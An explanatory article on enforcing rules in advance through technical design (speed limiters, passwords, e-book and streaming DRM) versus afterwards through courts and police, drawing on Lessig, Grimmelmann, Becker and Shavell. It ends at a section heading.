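# Enforcing rules in advance through technical design and afterwards through courts and police

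## What does it mean to enforce a rule before or after it is broken?

Anyone who makes a rule, whether a parliament, a company or a school, can enforce it in two broad ways. Ex-post enforcement (Latin for "from afterwards") happens after someone breaks the rule. The enforcer, such as a criminal court, finds the person responsible and imposes a penalty or a remedy, such as a fine, a prison term or an order to pay damages. In ex-ante enforcement ("from beforehand"), the enforcer arranges things in advance so that the forbidden act will fail or be much harder to carry out. Examples include a locked door and a film app with no way to save a copy.

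The contrast is far older than computers, but it matters more now because people do so much through software, and whoever writes the software can allow some acts and block others. Legal scholars took up the subject in the 1990s, when governments were unsure whether they could enforce any rules on the internet.

### One speed limit, four ways to enforce it

On a street with a limit of 50 km/h, a police officer on patrol can stop a speeding car and issue a penalty. Nothing in the street or the car prevents the driver from speeding, and on a day without a patrol the driver goes unpunished. Even when an officer is there, the penalty comes after the driver has already sped and endangered anyone crossing the road.

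A speed camera measures passing cars and photographs those over the limit. This automates detection, but the driver is still punished afterwards, through a legal procedure that takes weeks. In Britain, according to the government's guidance page *Speeding penalties*, a notice of intended prosecution is sent within 14 days, with a form on which the recipient must tell the police who was driving. The recipient has 28 days to return the form, and the driver then receives either a fixed penalty or a letter sending them to court. The minimum penalty is a £100 fine and three penalty points, and a driver who collects 12 points within three years can lose the right to drive.

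In *Code version 2.0*, the American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig (2006) gives the speed bump as an example of a structure that serves the same purpose as a speed limit by changing the road itself. A driver who takes the bump at 60 km/h immediately gets a hard jolt and perhaps a damaged suspension, without any police officer or court being involved. The bump also slows ambulances, which the law would let through. But drivers can still speed, since the jolt may be mild in a heavy off-road vehicle and nothing stops them from accelerating between bumps. Many technical barriers are like this, so the definition of ex-ante enforcement has to cover acts that become much harder as well as acts that fail outright.

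A limiter in the engine goes furthest in enforcing a speed limit in advance. A program compares the car's speed with a maximum and cuts the power when the car reaches it, so pressing the pedal further has no effect. To enforce the limit on a particular street rather than a top speed chosen by the carmaker, the limiter also needs the car's location and the limit that applies there, which can come from a digital map or a camera that reads road signs. On a steep descent, it would also have to brake. If all of this works, there is no speeding to detect or fine.

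Enforcement is "ex post" when the enforcer acts after a rule is broken, even if the prospect of a penalty changes what people do beforehand. Most drivers slow down when they see a patrol car, and many keep to the limit out of habit. Lessig points out that although an observer sees the law's sanction come after the act, the person under the law may be constrained well before it, either by the thought of the penalty or because they have come to accept the rule. He says, for example, that he is honest on his tax returns for reasons other than fear of jail.

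He points out that a lock still differs from a law in two ways. It works without police, prosecutors or courts, and it stops a thief who doesn't know it is there, whereas a secret law would deter nobody. Tien, in *Architectural Regulation and the Evolution of Social Norms*, sees the second difference as a reason to worry. People think about a law when they decide how to act, and other people must decide to enforce it. Design shapes the situation in which people act, and they may never notice that anyone has regulated them.

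### Licences, injunctions and automatic fines

Some legal controls are easy to confuse with technical prevention because the legal decision comes before the act, but they are enforced after it. The state tests people before it allows them to drive, for example, yet a person without a licence can still start a car and drive off. *Lawrence Lessig on the increasing regulation of cyberspace*, an essay in *Harvard Magazine* (2000), describes the licence as a certificate that the police demand when they stop a driver. Someone who has none then faces a penalty. Building permits are similar. So are injunctions, court orders that forbid a particular party to do something it may not have done yet. A newspaper under an injunction can still print the story, but its editors then risk punishment for contempt of court.

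A rule that requires permission is enforced ex ante when somebody checks the permission at the point of action and stops anyone who lacks it. A shop assistant who refuses to sell cigarettes without proof of age is enforcing the age limit ex ante, without any technology. A car that started only with a valid licence card in the dashboard would do the same for driving. The useful test for any control is what happens to a person who goes ahead without permission. If the act succeeds and a penalty follows, enforcement is ex post, even if the rule required paperwork beforehand.

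A computer that decides on a penalty may only be doing a clerk's or a judge's work faster, though it can look like "enforcement by code". In their history of law and computing, *Blockchain Technology as a Regulatory Technology*, De Filippi and Hassan (2018) describe one phase in which governments and businesses used software to help make decisions, for instance in taxation and credit scoring, and a later phase in which software began to enforce rules directly by fixing what a user can and cannot do. A program that calculates a surcharge on last year's unpaid tax belongs to the earlier phase, because it automates a decision about something that has already happened.

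London automated the enforcement of its congestion charge without using barriers. From February 2003 the city charged £5 a day for driving in the central district, rising to £8 in July 2005, and used cameras that read number plates to identify the cars that had been there. Lessig reports that after 18 months traffic delays had fallen by 32 percent and traffic within the city by 15 percent. These figures compare two periods, so other changes in the city may explain part of the fall, and for most drivers the charge was more a price than a punishment. Even so, the figures are a good reason not to assume that only a physical or technical barrier can change what large numbers of people do.

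### From the brick wall to "code is law"

The modern form of the contrast dates from the 1990s. In *The Constitution of Code* (1997), Lessig named three constraints on behaviour: law, social norms and nature. Law and norms both work through the threat of punishment, which comes from police, prosecutors and courts in the case of law, and from "neighbors and busybodies" in the case of norms. Nature constrains people directly, without a threat, as when a brick wall stops them from seeing what is behind it.

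Lessig argued that software takes the place of nature online. His example was America Online, then a popular internet service, which subscribers needed a password to enter. They no more considered whether to obey the password rule than whether to see through a wall. But people can rewrite software far more easily than they can alter the physical world, so a decision by a programmer or a government can reach users as though it were a fact about their surroundings. Lessig called this "a kind of naturalized politics". He acknowledged that Superman could choose to look through the wall and that a hacker might get into America Online without a password, but replied only that "we are neither supermen nor hackers".

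William Mitchell, an architect and computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had already written in *City of Bits* that "control of code is power", a passage recorded in Elon University's database of early predictions about the internet. Mitchell asked who would write the software, whom it would favour and how its writers would answer for it. Reidenberg (1998) argued in *Lex Informatica* that technical standards, system designs and even default settings impose rules on a network's users, alongside the rules set by governments. Reidenberg wanted policymakers to understand these technical rules and use them deliberately. Grimmelmann (2005) calls this article the most important precursor of Lessig's formulation. Kaminski (2023) concludes from it that anyone who writes law for technology also has to deal with the people who make technical rules, most of whom work outside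 legal institutions.

Lessig's book *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999) gave the scheme its familiar shape, with four constraints: law, norms, the market and architecture. Architecture here means the way the world is built, and online it means code. The second edition, *Code version 2.0*, explains the four through smoking:

- Law forbids shops to sell cigarettes to anyone under 18.
- Norms require a smoker to ask the other passengers before lighting up in a car.
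- The market sets the price of a packet.
- Architecture is the cigarette itself. One with a strong smell is harder to smoke in company, and one treated with nicotine is harder to give up.

Law, norms, the market and architecture also constrain people at different times. Under law and norms, a person can act first and be punished afterwards. A buyer pays the market price when making the purchase, and architecture constrains people as they attempt the act.

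A regulator can often replace one constraint with another. Suppose thieves are stealing car radios. Legislators could threaten them with life in prison, or manufacturers could build radios that stop working once removed from the car. Lessig thinks the redesign may well be cheaper, and he calls the life sentence barbaric for such a minor crime. Like the speed bump, the redesigned radio leaves the act possible. A thief can still pull it out of the dashboard, but it won't be worth selling.

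Later scholars found the scheme too neat. Cohen (2023) describes it as a "simple, flat taxonomy" of forces that are supposedly different in kind. The complaint is partly fair, because the London charge was a law, a price and a camera system at once. De Filippi and Hassan object to "architecture" in particular, because it puts a river in the same class as a bench that nobody can lie on. Both limit what people can do, but only the bench has a designer. The distinction matters for enforcement because people can demand reasons from a designer.

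The slogan "code is law" dates from the same years. A 1999 column, *The Code Is the Law*, called the spread of this "simple idea" the most significant change in internet politics. Hardly anyone noticed in 1995 when the Netscape browser introduced cookies, small files that help websites track visitors, but there was an outcry when Intel later announced a processor with a built-in identification number. Lessig himself credits Mitchell with calling code the "law" of cyberspace and Reidenberg with the Latin version.

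The slogan is a warning in Lessig's *Harvard Magazine* essay, though readers sometimes take it as praise for rule by software. Lessig argued that people write code, and that if governments stand back, companies will choose which freedoms it protects. He wanted citizens to examine software as critically as they examine acts of Congress. He accepted the lawyers' objection that code and law are different, and that a statute openly expresses a society's values in a way a program need not. He claimed only that one learns something by ignoring the differences for a while.

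### Laws about how things are built

Code and law also work together. Lessig uses the term indirect regulation for law that tells makers or operators how to design a product, so that the design constrains its users. His standard example is the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act, an American statute of 1994. The police could tap calls on older telephone networks by finding the right wire, because each call followed a predictable path. Tapping became much harder when newer digital networks no longer had to send calls along one path. Congress required telephone companies to design their networks so that the police could go on tapping them, rather than giving investigators more money or imposing heavier sentences to make up for the criminals the police would now miss. The government agreed, at least initially, to pay part of the cost. In 2005 the Federal Communications Commission,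 the American telecommunications regulator, applied a similar requirement to telephone calls over the internet.

Lessig observes that the method suited telephone companies because there were few of them and officials could easily check whether they had complied. Millions of callers would have been much harder to regulate.

But a wiretap helps the police gather evidence of a crime rather than prevent it, so this design rule served ex-post enforcement. A 1996 law used the same technique for prevention by providing for the V-chip, a television component that lets parents block programmes according to their ratings. Lessig treats this as indirect regulation too. Indirect regulation is thus a way of making law that can support either kind of enforcement. The maker's own duty usually remains an ordinary legal one. If a statute required a limiter in every new car, the limiter would enforce the rule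 against drivers ex ante, by making the pedal stop responding, while a regulator would enforce it ex post, by bringing proceedings against a carmaker that left the limiter out.

### Two claims about code

Two decades after Lessig wrote about the brick wall, De Filippi and Hassan restated the contrast in terms of institutions. Their example is digital rights management, which uses software or hardware to limit how people can open, copy or use a digital work. Without it, a copyright owner must wait for an infringement and then turn to "courts and police". With it, the rule takes effect before any breach, by making infringement very difficult. They add that experts may find workarounds, but that most people "have no choice but to comply with the rules of the code".

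That account claims both that code prevents breaches, whereas law can only punish them, and that most people cannot get around the code. Lessig assumes the second claim in a single sentence about supermen and hackers, and neither work measures how often barriers hold or how many people get past them.

Each claim can fail while the other holds. If the map in a car's limiter shows 80 km/h on a street where the limit is 50, drivers will break the law without evading the limiter. A limiter may also be accurate on every road and still achieve little if owners learn how to switch it off. Whether the second claim holds can also change over time. De Filippi and Hassan themselves note that programmers have published tools for removing copy protection. Writing such a tool takes skill, but running someone else's may take very little, so an unchanged barrier can come to stop fewer people.

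## How does code stop an act before it happens?

A program can stop an act that depends on something the program controls. For example, to read email through a provider's website, a person has to request the messages from the provider's server, which can reject the request. A control point is the place in a system, such as a server, an app or a chip, where a program checks an act and allows or blocks it.

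### From request to refusal

Logging in to the email account involves four steps:

1. A request reaches the control point. The browser sends the account name and password to the server.
2. The program identifies the requester by checking the password against its record for that account.
3. It compares the request with a stored rule, such as one that lets account holders open only their own messages.
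4. It carries out the request or refuses it.

A person who types the wrong password stays logged out, and the system does not change. Hicks (2022) points out in *Transparency, Compliance, And Contestability When Code Is(n't) Law* that the system's operator therefore needs no procedure for punishing that person.

The check is only as reliable as the information it uses. Anyone who has learned a password can use the account, even if they don't own it. If the stored rule is wrong or the record is out of date, the check may cause a wrongful block, in which a technical barrier stops a lawful act by mistake.

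Programs also rule out acts without checking anything. *Regulation by Software* (Grimmelmann, 2005) gives the example of a calculator program. Nobody can write a letter with it, because its programmer never gave it a way to handle text.

### How a library lends an e-book

An email provider keeps messages on its own server until it has checked the password. But a library that lends an e-book has to hand over the whole file, and its lending limits must still work on a tablet with no internet connection. Digital rights management (DRM) enforces those limits by encrypting the file and controlling the key.

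One such system is Licensed Content Protection (LCP), described in the Readium Foundation's *Readium Licensed Content Protection 1.0* (2019). The provider first generates a content key, a long number unique to the book, and uses it to encrypt the text and pictures. The cover and table of contents stay readable. Anyone can copy the encrypted file, but the text and pictures are unreadable without the content key.

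To make each borrower's licence, the provider then runs the borrower's passphrase through a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a fixed-length number and is impractical to reverse. The provider uses this number, called the user key, to encrypt the content key, and puts the encrypted content key in the licence.

The licence also lists what the borrower may do. In the specification's example, the borrower may print ten pages and copy 10,000 characters over three weeks. For books without page divisions, the specification defines a page as 1,024 characters. According to EDRLab's *Readium LCP*, start and end dates are especially useful for library lending.

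Finally, the provider adds a digital signature, a number calculated from the licence's contents with a key that only the provider holds. If a borrower changed the ten pages to a thousand, the signature would no longer match the contents and the reading app would reject the licence.

When the borrower opens the book, the app runs the checks listed in Readium's *Import a DRM license*. It confirms that the provider's certificate is genuine and has not been revoked, that the signature matches the licence, that the user key is correct, and that the time on the device falls between the start and end dates. It then uses the user key to decrypt the content key, and the content key to decrypt the book.

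The encryption enforces only some of these limits. Without the passphrase, a person cannot read the book in any app, because the file is unreadable until the right key decrypts it. But the content key unlocks the entire book, so the ten-page limit holds only if the app counts the pages printed and refuses to print more. A different app that obtained the key could print everything. Readium's *Content Protection*, a guide for developers, likewise leaves it to the reading app to check whether a book is restricted before displaying it.

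### How a streaming service releases a film

A streaming service can add a check on its own server when a viewer presses play. *Encrypted Media Extensions* (2026), a draft from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, describes how a web page works with a decryption module on the viewer's device. The extensions can be used with many different digital rights management (DRM) systems.

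The encrypted film file carries a readable label that identifies the keys it needs. The page passes this label to the decryption module, which produces a licence request. In the PlayReady system, according to Microsoft's *Glossary and Abbreviations*, the request describes the viewer's device or app, lists the requested rights and identifies the key. The page sends the request to a licence server, and the streaming company can check whether the viewer has a valid subscription. If so, the server returns a licence containing the key, and the module decrypts the film as it plays.

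The company can also choose which versions of a film each device can play. The draft advises companies to use separate keys for versions with different rules, so a server can send a device the key for standard definition and withhold the one for high definition. According to *Widevine security levels*, a device must meet the highest security level in Google's Widevine system to stream in high definition.

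Once the licence expires, the module stops using the key that the server released. It may also block playback if the connection to the screen lacks the required protection, because a viewer could otherwise record the decrypted film from the cable.

### Who holds the machine?

The email provider runs its password check on its own server. Outsiders can send requests to that server, but they would have to break into it to read its memory or change its program. Anderson (2008), in *Copyright and DRM*, suggests that offering software only as an online service may be the "ultimate copyright protection". Customers never receive a copy of the program, but they also cannot use it offline or keep an older version they prefer, and the seller may end up controlling their data.

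A film is harder to protect in this way because it has to reach the viewer's screen. Seltzer (2010) explains in *The Imperfect Is the Enemy of the Good* that a buyer needs the key to watch an encrypted disc, but having the key also gives the buyer everything needed to copy it. So the studio puts the key in a "black box", a player program or device that will show the film but not copy it, and must then protect the box as carefully as the film.

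Ordinary encryption protects a message between two people from an eavesdropper. Seltzer explains that in DRM the recipient is also the eavesdropper, and owns the computer that does the decrypting. The owner can copy the decrypted film out of the computer's memory, or run the player inside a simulated computer and record the output.

The owner can also rewrite the program. Anderson recalls hobbyists who went through commercial software with a debugger, a tool for following a program step by step, and removed every instruction that called the copy-protection routines, so the routines never ran. The e-book app checks the expiry date against the device's own clock, which the borrower can usually reset, whereas a server would use a clock the provider controls.

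Hardware can limit what owners do with their own devices. Many devices contain a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the processor that the main operating system cannot inspect. *Developing SL3000 Products*, a guide for makers of PlayReady devices, requires them to keep decrypted film out of reach of any code outside this area. Even an owner who controls every ordinary program on the device should therefore be unable to use one to copy the film.

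But the owner also has the chip and can examine it in a laboratory. Commercial pirates did this to the smartcards that pay-television companies issued to subscribers. The companies eventually built secret encryption algorithms into the cards' processors, and Anderson writes that this left only a few dozen laboratories capable of an attack.

### Is software a kind of wall?

Lessig classed code as a kind of architecture, like walls and speed bumps. Grimmelmann agrees that the two have much in common, but argues that software is a distinct kind of regulator because it is automated, immediate and plastic.

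Once its maker has finished it, software works automatically, like a lock, with no further human decisions. Grimmelmann estimated that a $1,000 computer of the time could perform about 100 quadrillion operations over its life, so checking one more request would cost almost nothing.

Code enforces a rule immediately because it prevents an act instead of punishing it later. But the program must allow or refuse the act at the moment someone attempts it, using only the facts that are available then and that the programmer thought to include. A court can take months to investigate, and can consider something that nobody foresaw when the rule was written.

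Grimmelmann uses "plastic" to mean that programmers can implement almost any rule they can state exactly. They could build a virtual drinks machine that refuses to serve anyone who has ever hit or shaken another machine. They could also make it empty itself for any customer who pays with a dime and presses the cola button three times in under eight seconds, but only during one five-minute period before dawn each month. Grimmelmann supports the general claim with the Church–Turing thesis from computer science, which he takes to mean that all moderately sophisticated programming languages can express the same processes, so programmers can write the same rules in any of them.

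Grimmelmann argues for treating software separately from walls and law because it has the advantages of both. It works automatically and immediately, as a wall does, but it can also apply complicated rules, which a wall can't. Law can make fine distinctions too, but people have to apply it, usually after the event. Unlike a speed bump, a speed limiter could make an exception for an ambulance if it had a reliable way to recognise one.

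The e-book licence supports the argument, since no physical lock could limit a reader to printing ten pages within three weeks. But software can only enforce a rule that depends on something a computer can detect. The app can count the pages a borrower prints, but it can't detect whether they are for a class or for sale. Grimmelmann accepts that software cannot implement every rule, and that the law may still have to deal with people who evade it.

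### Rules that users cannot see

Judges normally explain their decisions, so people can learn what a law forbids and who made it. Users of a program may see only that it allowed one act and refused another. Grimmelmann argues that they may therefore have no reasonable way to find the line between allowed and forbidden acts.

Apple's iTunes limited how many times a user could copy the same playlist to a CD, but it wasn't clear how much a user had to change a playlist before the program would treat it as new. Users could experiment, but they learned about only one case from each attempt, and Grimmelmann cites research showing that working out a general rule from such results is often infeasible. Discrimination can also be hard to detect because users see only how the program treats them.

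Sometimes even the programmers cannot explain a program's decision. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue played better chess than the team that built it. Its code fully determined its response to any position, but it reached each move through millions of smaller decisions, and no person could apply the same rule without repeating them all.

Users may also not realize that someone has made a rule. Most streaming players of the time had no button for saving a film or song. Grimmelmann says their makers usually left it out deliberately to protect copyright holders, but a user could easily mistake its absence for a technical limitation. When some customers moved abroad and the music they had bought through iTunes stopped working, it was unclear whether anyone had intended this.

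Grimmelmann claims only that software can regulate people without being transparent. The LCP specification is public, as EDRLab points out, and its licences list the limits in a form that an app could show to the reader. Microsoft, by contrast, did not publish how the "black box" in its Windows media player worked. A company that hides keys on its customers' computers has a reason to keep the design secret, but it could still tell customers what the rules are.

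Grimmelmann wrote that programs could offer only explanations drafted in advance, because computers could not hold a conversation. Chatbots now can, but he also warned that an explanation is of little use unless users can check that it is accurate, and a fluent answer from a chatbot does not give them a way to check.

### How impossible is "impossible"?

Hicks observes that a system can be secure only against a stated threat model, which is a set of assumptions about what an attacker can do and how hard certain tasks are. A barrier that one person cannot pass may be easy for another.

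Cryptography provides the strongest barriers. As Seltzer notes, even a 64-bit key has 2^64 possible values, or about 1.8 × 10^19, and every extra bit doubles the number. The LCP specification's examples use 256-bit encryption, so a stranger without the passphrase cannot feasibly try every possible content key.

The passphrase may be much easier to guess than the content key. The hint in the specification's sample licence reads "Enter your email address". If a provider used email addresses as passphrases, anyone who knew the borrower's address could open the book, however long the content key was.

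Poorly designed encryption can also be broken. The scheme protecting DVDs used 40-bit keys, of which there are about 1.1 trillion. But Anderson describes a flaw that let an attacker find a disc's key in about 34 million (2^25) steps, roughly 1/33,000 of the work of trying every key.

The DVD scheme was safe only while outsiders did not know how it worked. This broke Kerckhoffs' principle, a basic rule of cryptography that a system should stay secure even if an attacker knows everything about it except the key. The DVD consortium also required makers of player software to disguise their code. Anderson thinks this may have raised the effort needed to work out the design from a few days to a few weeks. The scheme nonetheless held for about three years.

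Obscurity can be enough to enforce a software licence when nobody looks closely. In 1981 Anderson worked for a company whose stock-control software stopped every few months and displayed a fault number and a request to call technical support. Support gave licensed customers a password to restart the software and sent a salesman to anyone else. A customer who understood the trick could easily have defeated it, but the person who saw the message was usually a junior clerk, who called support.

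DRM companies set their own requirements in similar terms. Microsoft's *Compliance & Robustness Rules* specify how strongly manufacturers must protect each part of a PlayReady product. *Developing SL3000 Products* requires them to protect video against people using widely available tools, specialised tools or professional software. It requires only that interception be difficult for people using professional hardware tools.

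Other barriers rely only on inconvenience. DVD region codes were supposed to stop a disc sold in one part of the world from playing in another. But customers preferred players that ignored the codes, and manufacturers, who lost nothing when a disc played in the wrong region, made sure buyers knew how to switch the restriction off. Seltzer reports that users of many early players could do this with a few extra presses on the remote control.

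Even a perfectly protected video player has to show the film, so a viewer can record it by pointing a camera at the screen. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, a 2001 case about software for decrypting DVDs, an American appeals court mentioned this as one way to make lawful use of extracts from a film. The copy looks worse than the original, but making it takes no technical skill.

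## How do courts and police deter, and when does prevention cost less?

When a barrier fails, or nobody has built one, enforcement depends on what happens after someone breaks the rule. Somebody has to notice the breach and report it. The police have to find a suspect and collect evidence, a prosecutor has to bring the case, and a court has to convict the offender and set a penalty. Every step costs money and loses some cases.

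### From the breach to the penalty

The Office for National Statistics (ONS) asks a sample of people in England and Wales about crimes they have suffered. From its survey for the year ending December 2025, it estimated that there had been 327,000 domestic burglaries. Police figures leave out some of these because, as ONS explains, they cover only crimes that somebody reported and the police recorded.

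The Home Office's *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2025 to 2026* (2026) reports that police closed 72.4 percent of the residential burglaries recorded in the year to March 2026 without identifying a suspect. Only 5.0 percent had led to a charge or a summons, which orders a suspect to appear in court. The remaining 23 percent or so were still open or had ended for other reasons, such as too little evidence against a suspect or a victim who did not support a prosecution. When the police brought a charge, it typically took them 56 days.

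The figure for shoplifting was much higher, at 23.2 percent. The Home Office suggests this is because shops often have camera footage or have already detained the thief when the police arrive. But the figure probably overstates the risk to shoplifters, because it leaves out thefts that nobody notices, and a shop that is holding a thief has an obvious reason to call the police.

The charge rate for burglary also overstates the risk of punishment for a single offence. Police charge someone in 5 percent of reported burglaries. If, for illustration, victims report two-thirds of burglaries and courts convict four-fifths of the people charged, the chance that a burglary ends in a conviction is 2/3 × 0.05 × 4/5, or about 2.7 percent. But someone who committed 20 burglaries, each with the same independent 2.7 percent chance, would have about a 42 percent chance of at least one conviction.

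American figures show a similar gap between theft and violence. According to the FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026), the police cleared 17.4 percent of reported property crimes and 47.4 percent of reported violent crimes in 2025. The police usually clear a crime by making an arrest, but they can also clear it by identifying an offender they cannot arrest, so these percentages are not directly comparable with the British ones.

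Police can do far better when they put more work into a case and start with more evidence. In England and Wales, 61.5 percent of the homicides recorded in the year to March 2026 had led to a charge when the Home Office published its figures, and that share will probably grow. For homicides recorded three years earlier, it rose from 58.2 to 77.6 percent as investigations finished.

### The gain and the expected penalty

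Even a small chance of punishment may deter people if the punishment is heavy enough. In *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, the economist Gary Becker (1974) assumed that people decide whether to commit a crime much as they make other choices. They commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from spending the same time and money on something else. On this view, offenders differ from other people in what they stand to gain and lose, not necessarily in their motives.

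In the simplest version of the model, a person breaks a rule if:

gain > p × f

The expected penalty is p times f, where p is the chance of being caught and punished and f is the size of the punishment in money. For a prison sentence, f includes lost earnings and whatever the person would pay to avoid losing their freedom, so the same sentence is a bigger penalty for someone with a well-paid job.

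Suppose someone could steal a bicycle worth £300 to them. The chance of punishment is 5 percent, and the punishment is as bad for them as losing £4,000. The expected penalty is 0.05 × £4,000 = £200, so they steal the bicycle. If the police doubled the chance of punishment to 10 percent, the expected penalty would be £400 and they would leave the bicycle alone. Doubling the punishment to £8,000 instead would have the same effect.

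A lock reduces the thief's gain. If cutting it takes tools and time that the thief values at £150, the gain falls to £150, and the original expected penalty of £200 is now enough to deter the theft. A breakable barrier can therefore prevent a theft when combined with an expected penalty that would be too low by itself.

The expected penalty can change while the law stays the same. The Home Office reports that 11.1 percent of recorded offences with a victim led to a charge or summons in the year to March 2016, 4.6 percent in the year to March 2022 and 7.3 percent in the latest year. If reporting, convictions and sentences had stayed constant, the expected penalty would have more than halved between 2016 and 2022.

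### Does certainty deter more than severity?

At first sight, doubling the chance of conviction (p) costs more than doubling the punishment (f), because it takes more police officers, judges and juries, whereas a legislature can raise a fine by changing a number. Becker points out that if only the expected penalty mattered, a government could save money by catching very few offenders and punishing them extremely harshly. He thinks this helps explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries combined severe punishments with a low chance of conviction.

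But people with experience of the courts have long thought that the chance of punishment matters more than its severity. Becker quotes a British judge, Lord Shawness, who wrote in 1965 that "certainty of detection is far more important than severity of punishment". He also cites early estimates by Smigel and Ehrlich, who compared American states on seven serious crimes. States had fewer offences where conviction was more likely or punishment was heavier, but the chance of conviction usually had the larger effect.

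If raising the probability of punishment deters crime more than raising the penalty in the same proportion, Becker's model implies that offenders like risk. A 10 percent chance of losing £4,000 and a 5 percent chance of losing £8,000 both have an expected penalty of £400. A cautious person would fear the larger loss more, but a gambler would prefer that risk because it leaves a 95 percent chance of losing nothing. A simpler explanation may be that a burglar can see a police car at the end of the street but may not know that Parliament has lengthened the sentence for burglary.

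Comparisons between states are weak evidence of cause, however. A wave of burglaries can leave detectives with too many cases and lower the conviction rate, so states with more burglary could have lower conviction rates even if no burglar had been deterred. When the criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed the later research in 2013, he still found much more consistent evidence that the certainty of punishment deters crime than that its severity does. Nearly all of that evidence concerned the chance of being caught, rather than the chance of punishment after an arrest. It is therefore a stronger argument for spending on police whom offenders expect to encounter than for longer sentences.

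The finding also supports technical barriers, since anyone who can't get around a program that blocks an act gains nothing by attempting it.

### Preventing acts, punishing acts and punishing harm

Becker's model is about how much to punish, but other economists asked when to intervene. In the title of a 1977 article, Donald Wittman describes "prior regulation" versus "post liability" as a choice between monitoring inputs and monitoring outputs. On a road, the input is how people drive and the output is the crashes they cause.

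Shavell (1993), in *The Optimal Structure of Law Enforcement*, classified enforcement methods by the type of sanction, the stage at which someone acts and who does so. A later chapter by the same economist, *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law* (2003), divides the timing into three stages. For speeding they would be as follows:

- Preventing the act: a limiter keeps the car from going too fast.
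- Punishing the act: a driver pays a fine for speeding, even if nobody was hurt.
- Punishing the harm: a driver who hits someone pays damages.

A fine for speeding and damages for a crash are both ex-post enforcement, because the driver has already broken the rule, but they work differently when offenders have little money. Shavell gives the example of an act that has a 10 percent chance of causing harm of 1,000 and benefits the person who does it by 50. The expected harm is 100, so the act does more harm than good. If the person pays only when harm occurs, a payment of 500 is needed to deter them, since 10 percent of 500 is 50. Someone with assets of 200 can't pay that much, so they will go ahead. But if the state always penalizes the act itself, it can deter anyone with assets of 50 or more.

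Courts have far fewer cases when they punish harm rather than dangerous acts, because most careless driving and most ice left on the pavement hurt nobody. Shavell's illustrative guess is that courts would have at least a thousand times as many cases if they had to judge every act that might cause an accident, though he describes much of this discussion as conjecture. Courts would also find it harder to decide which acts were dangerous, because there would be no injury to serve as evidence.

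### Four considerations in choosing the timing

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, compared safety rules that apply in advance with liability, the duty to pay for harm afterwards. He argued that the choice between them depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the wrongdoer can pay, whether anyone is likely to sue, and what each method costs to run.

**Knowledge of the risk.** If officials do not know how dangerous an exposed live wire is on a particular site, they can let the site's owner decide whether to leave it exposed and make the owner pay for any injury. The owner then has a reason to use what they know about who walks past. But if a government knows that an insecticide causes cancer and farmers do not, the threat of a lawsuit won't make the farmers careful, and a ban may work better. Shavell notes that the government could also tell the farmers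 about the risk, if it could reach them at reasonable cost.

*Regulation versus Litigation* adds that agencies tend to employ specialists, or people who are supposed to be specialists, while courts rely on generalist judges and juries who hear experts as witnesses. An agency may therefore understand an insecticide's chemistry better than a jury would, but know less than a farmer about how the farmer uses it.

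**Ability to pay.** A cinema fire can do far more damage than the owner could pay for. Once the owner has lost everything, a larger award of damages makes no difference. The same applies to the operator of a nuclear power station, although its assets are much greater.

Victims can usually identify the other driver in a car crash. It is much harder to trace a case of cancer to a radiation leak years earlier, or to discover who polluted a reservoir. Someone who expects to stay unidentified has little to fear from civil or criminal penalties.

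A fence around a reservoir may be cheaper than guards who patrol the shore and courts that punish polluters. But prevention can also cost more. As Shavell remarks, putting a police officer in every car to stop bad driving would be absurdly expensive, so the state punishes bad drivers instead.

Software weakens that last example, because a speed limiter does part of the job of an officer in the passenger seat at almost no cost per check. But cheap checking doesn't solve the problem of knowledge, so software is most useful for preventing offences that vary little from case to case.

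### Combining prevention with liability

Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, expressed these considerations mathematically. A firm spends x on care, and p(x) is the probability that it causes an accident, which falls as x rises. If an accident would do harm h, the best level of care is the one that minimises:

x + p(x) × h

Under liability, however, victims sue only with probability q, and the firm can't pay more than its assets, y. So the firm instead minimises:

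x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

Here min(h, y) is the smaller of the harm and the assets. A firm with assets of £200,000 that could do £1 million of damage and has a 50% chance of being sued will take only as much care as if the harm were £100,000.

A regulator in this model can require a level of care whatever a firm's assets. But it doesn't know how much harm each firm could do, so it has to set one standard for all of them, based on the average. Relatively safe firms then spend too much on care and dangerous ones too little. Regulation therefore does better than liability when firms can't pay for the harm they cause, are unlikely to be sued or are much alike, and liability does better otherwise.

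Using both regulation and liability often gives the best result. The regulator sets a minimum that binds even firms too poor to fear a lawsuit, and the threat of liability leads richer and more dangerous firms to do more than the minimum. The minimum can then be lower than under regulation alone, which saves the safest firms money. In the model, adding liability brings no improvement if nearly every firm is too poor to pay or too hard to sue, and regulation is unnecessary if every firm can pay in full and is certain to be sued.

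In fire safety, for example, an inspector can easily check whether a restaurant has sprinklers, and officials can be fairly confident that sprinklers are worth their cost. But an inspector can't keep checking whether the staff have left oily rags in a cupboard. So, as Shavell explains, the state requires sprinklers but relies on the fear of a lawsuit to make the owner keep oily rags out of cupboards. Having sprinklers generally doesn't protect the owner from liability if the rags catch fire.

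People also buy their own protection in addition to relying on police and courts. Becker cites official estimates that in 1965 American governments spent more than $4 billion on police, criminal courts and punishment, while private buyers spent about $2 billion on burglar alarms, guards and other protection. Both figures are incomplete, and the private one leaves out precautions such as taking a taxi or moving to a suburb.

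Legal scholars disagree about which method to rely on more. Galle (2015), in *In Praise of Ex Ante Regulation*, accepted that rules applied afterwards use more information when the people they regulate differ. But he argued that they can be very costly to society, especially when limited liability protects the wealth that owners hold outside their firms. His simulations suggested that even a little information gathered in advance can greatly reduce the cost of treating different people alike. A speed limiter with a map of local limits works on the same principle, since it needs to know only each street's limit to avoid imposing a single maximum everywhere.

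A reply, *In Praise of (Some) Ex Post Regulation* (2016), argued that many problems need enforcement both in advance and afterwards, and that liability can lead to rules set in advance. A company that insures restaurants against lawsuits must pay if a customer is burned in a fire, so it has a reason to demand sprinklers before it sells a policy. Insurance also weakens the objection that small firms can't pay damages, provided they buy it.

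### What courts do besides deter

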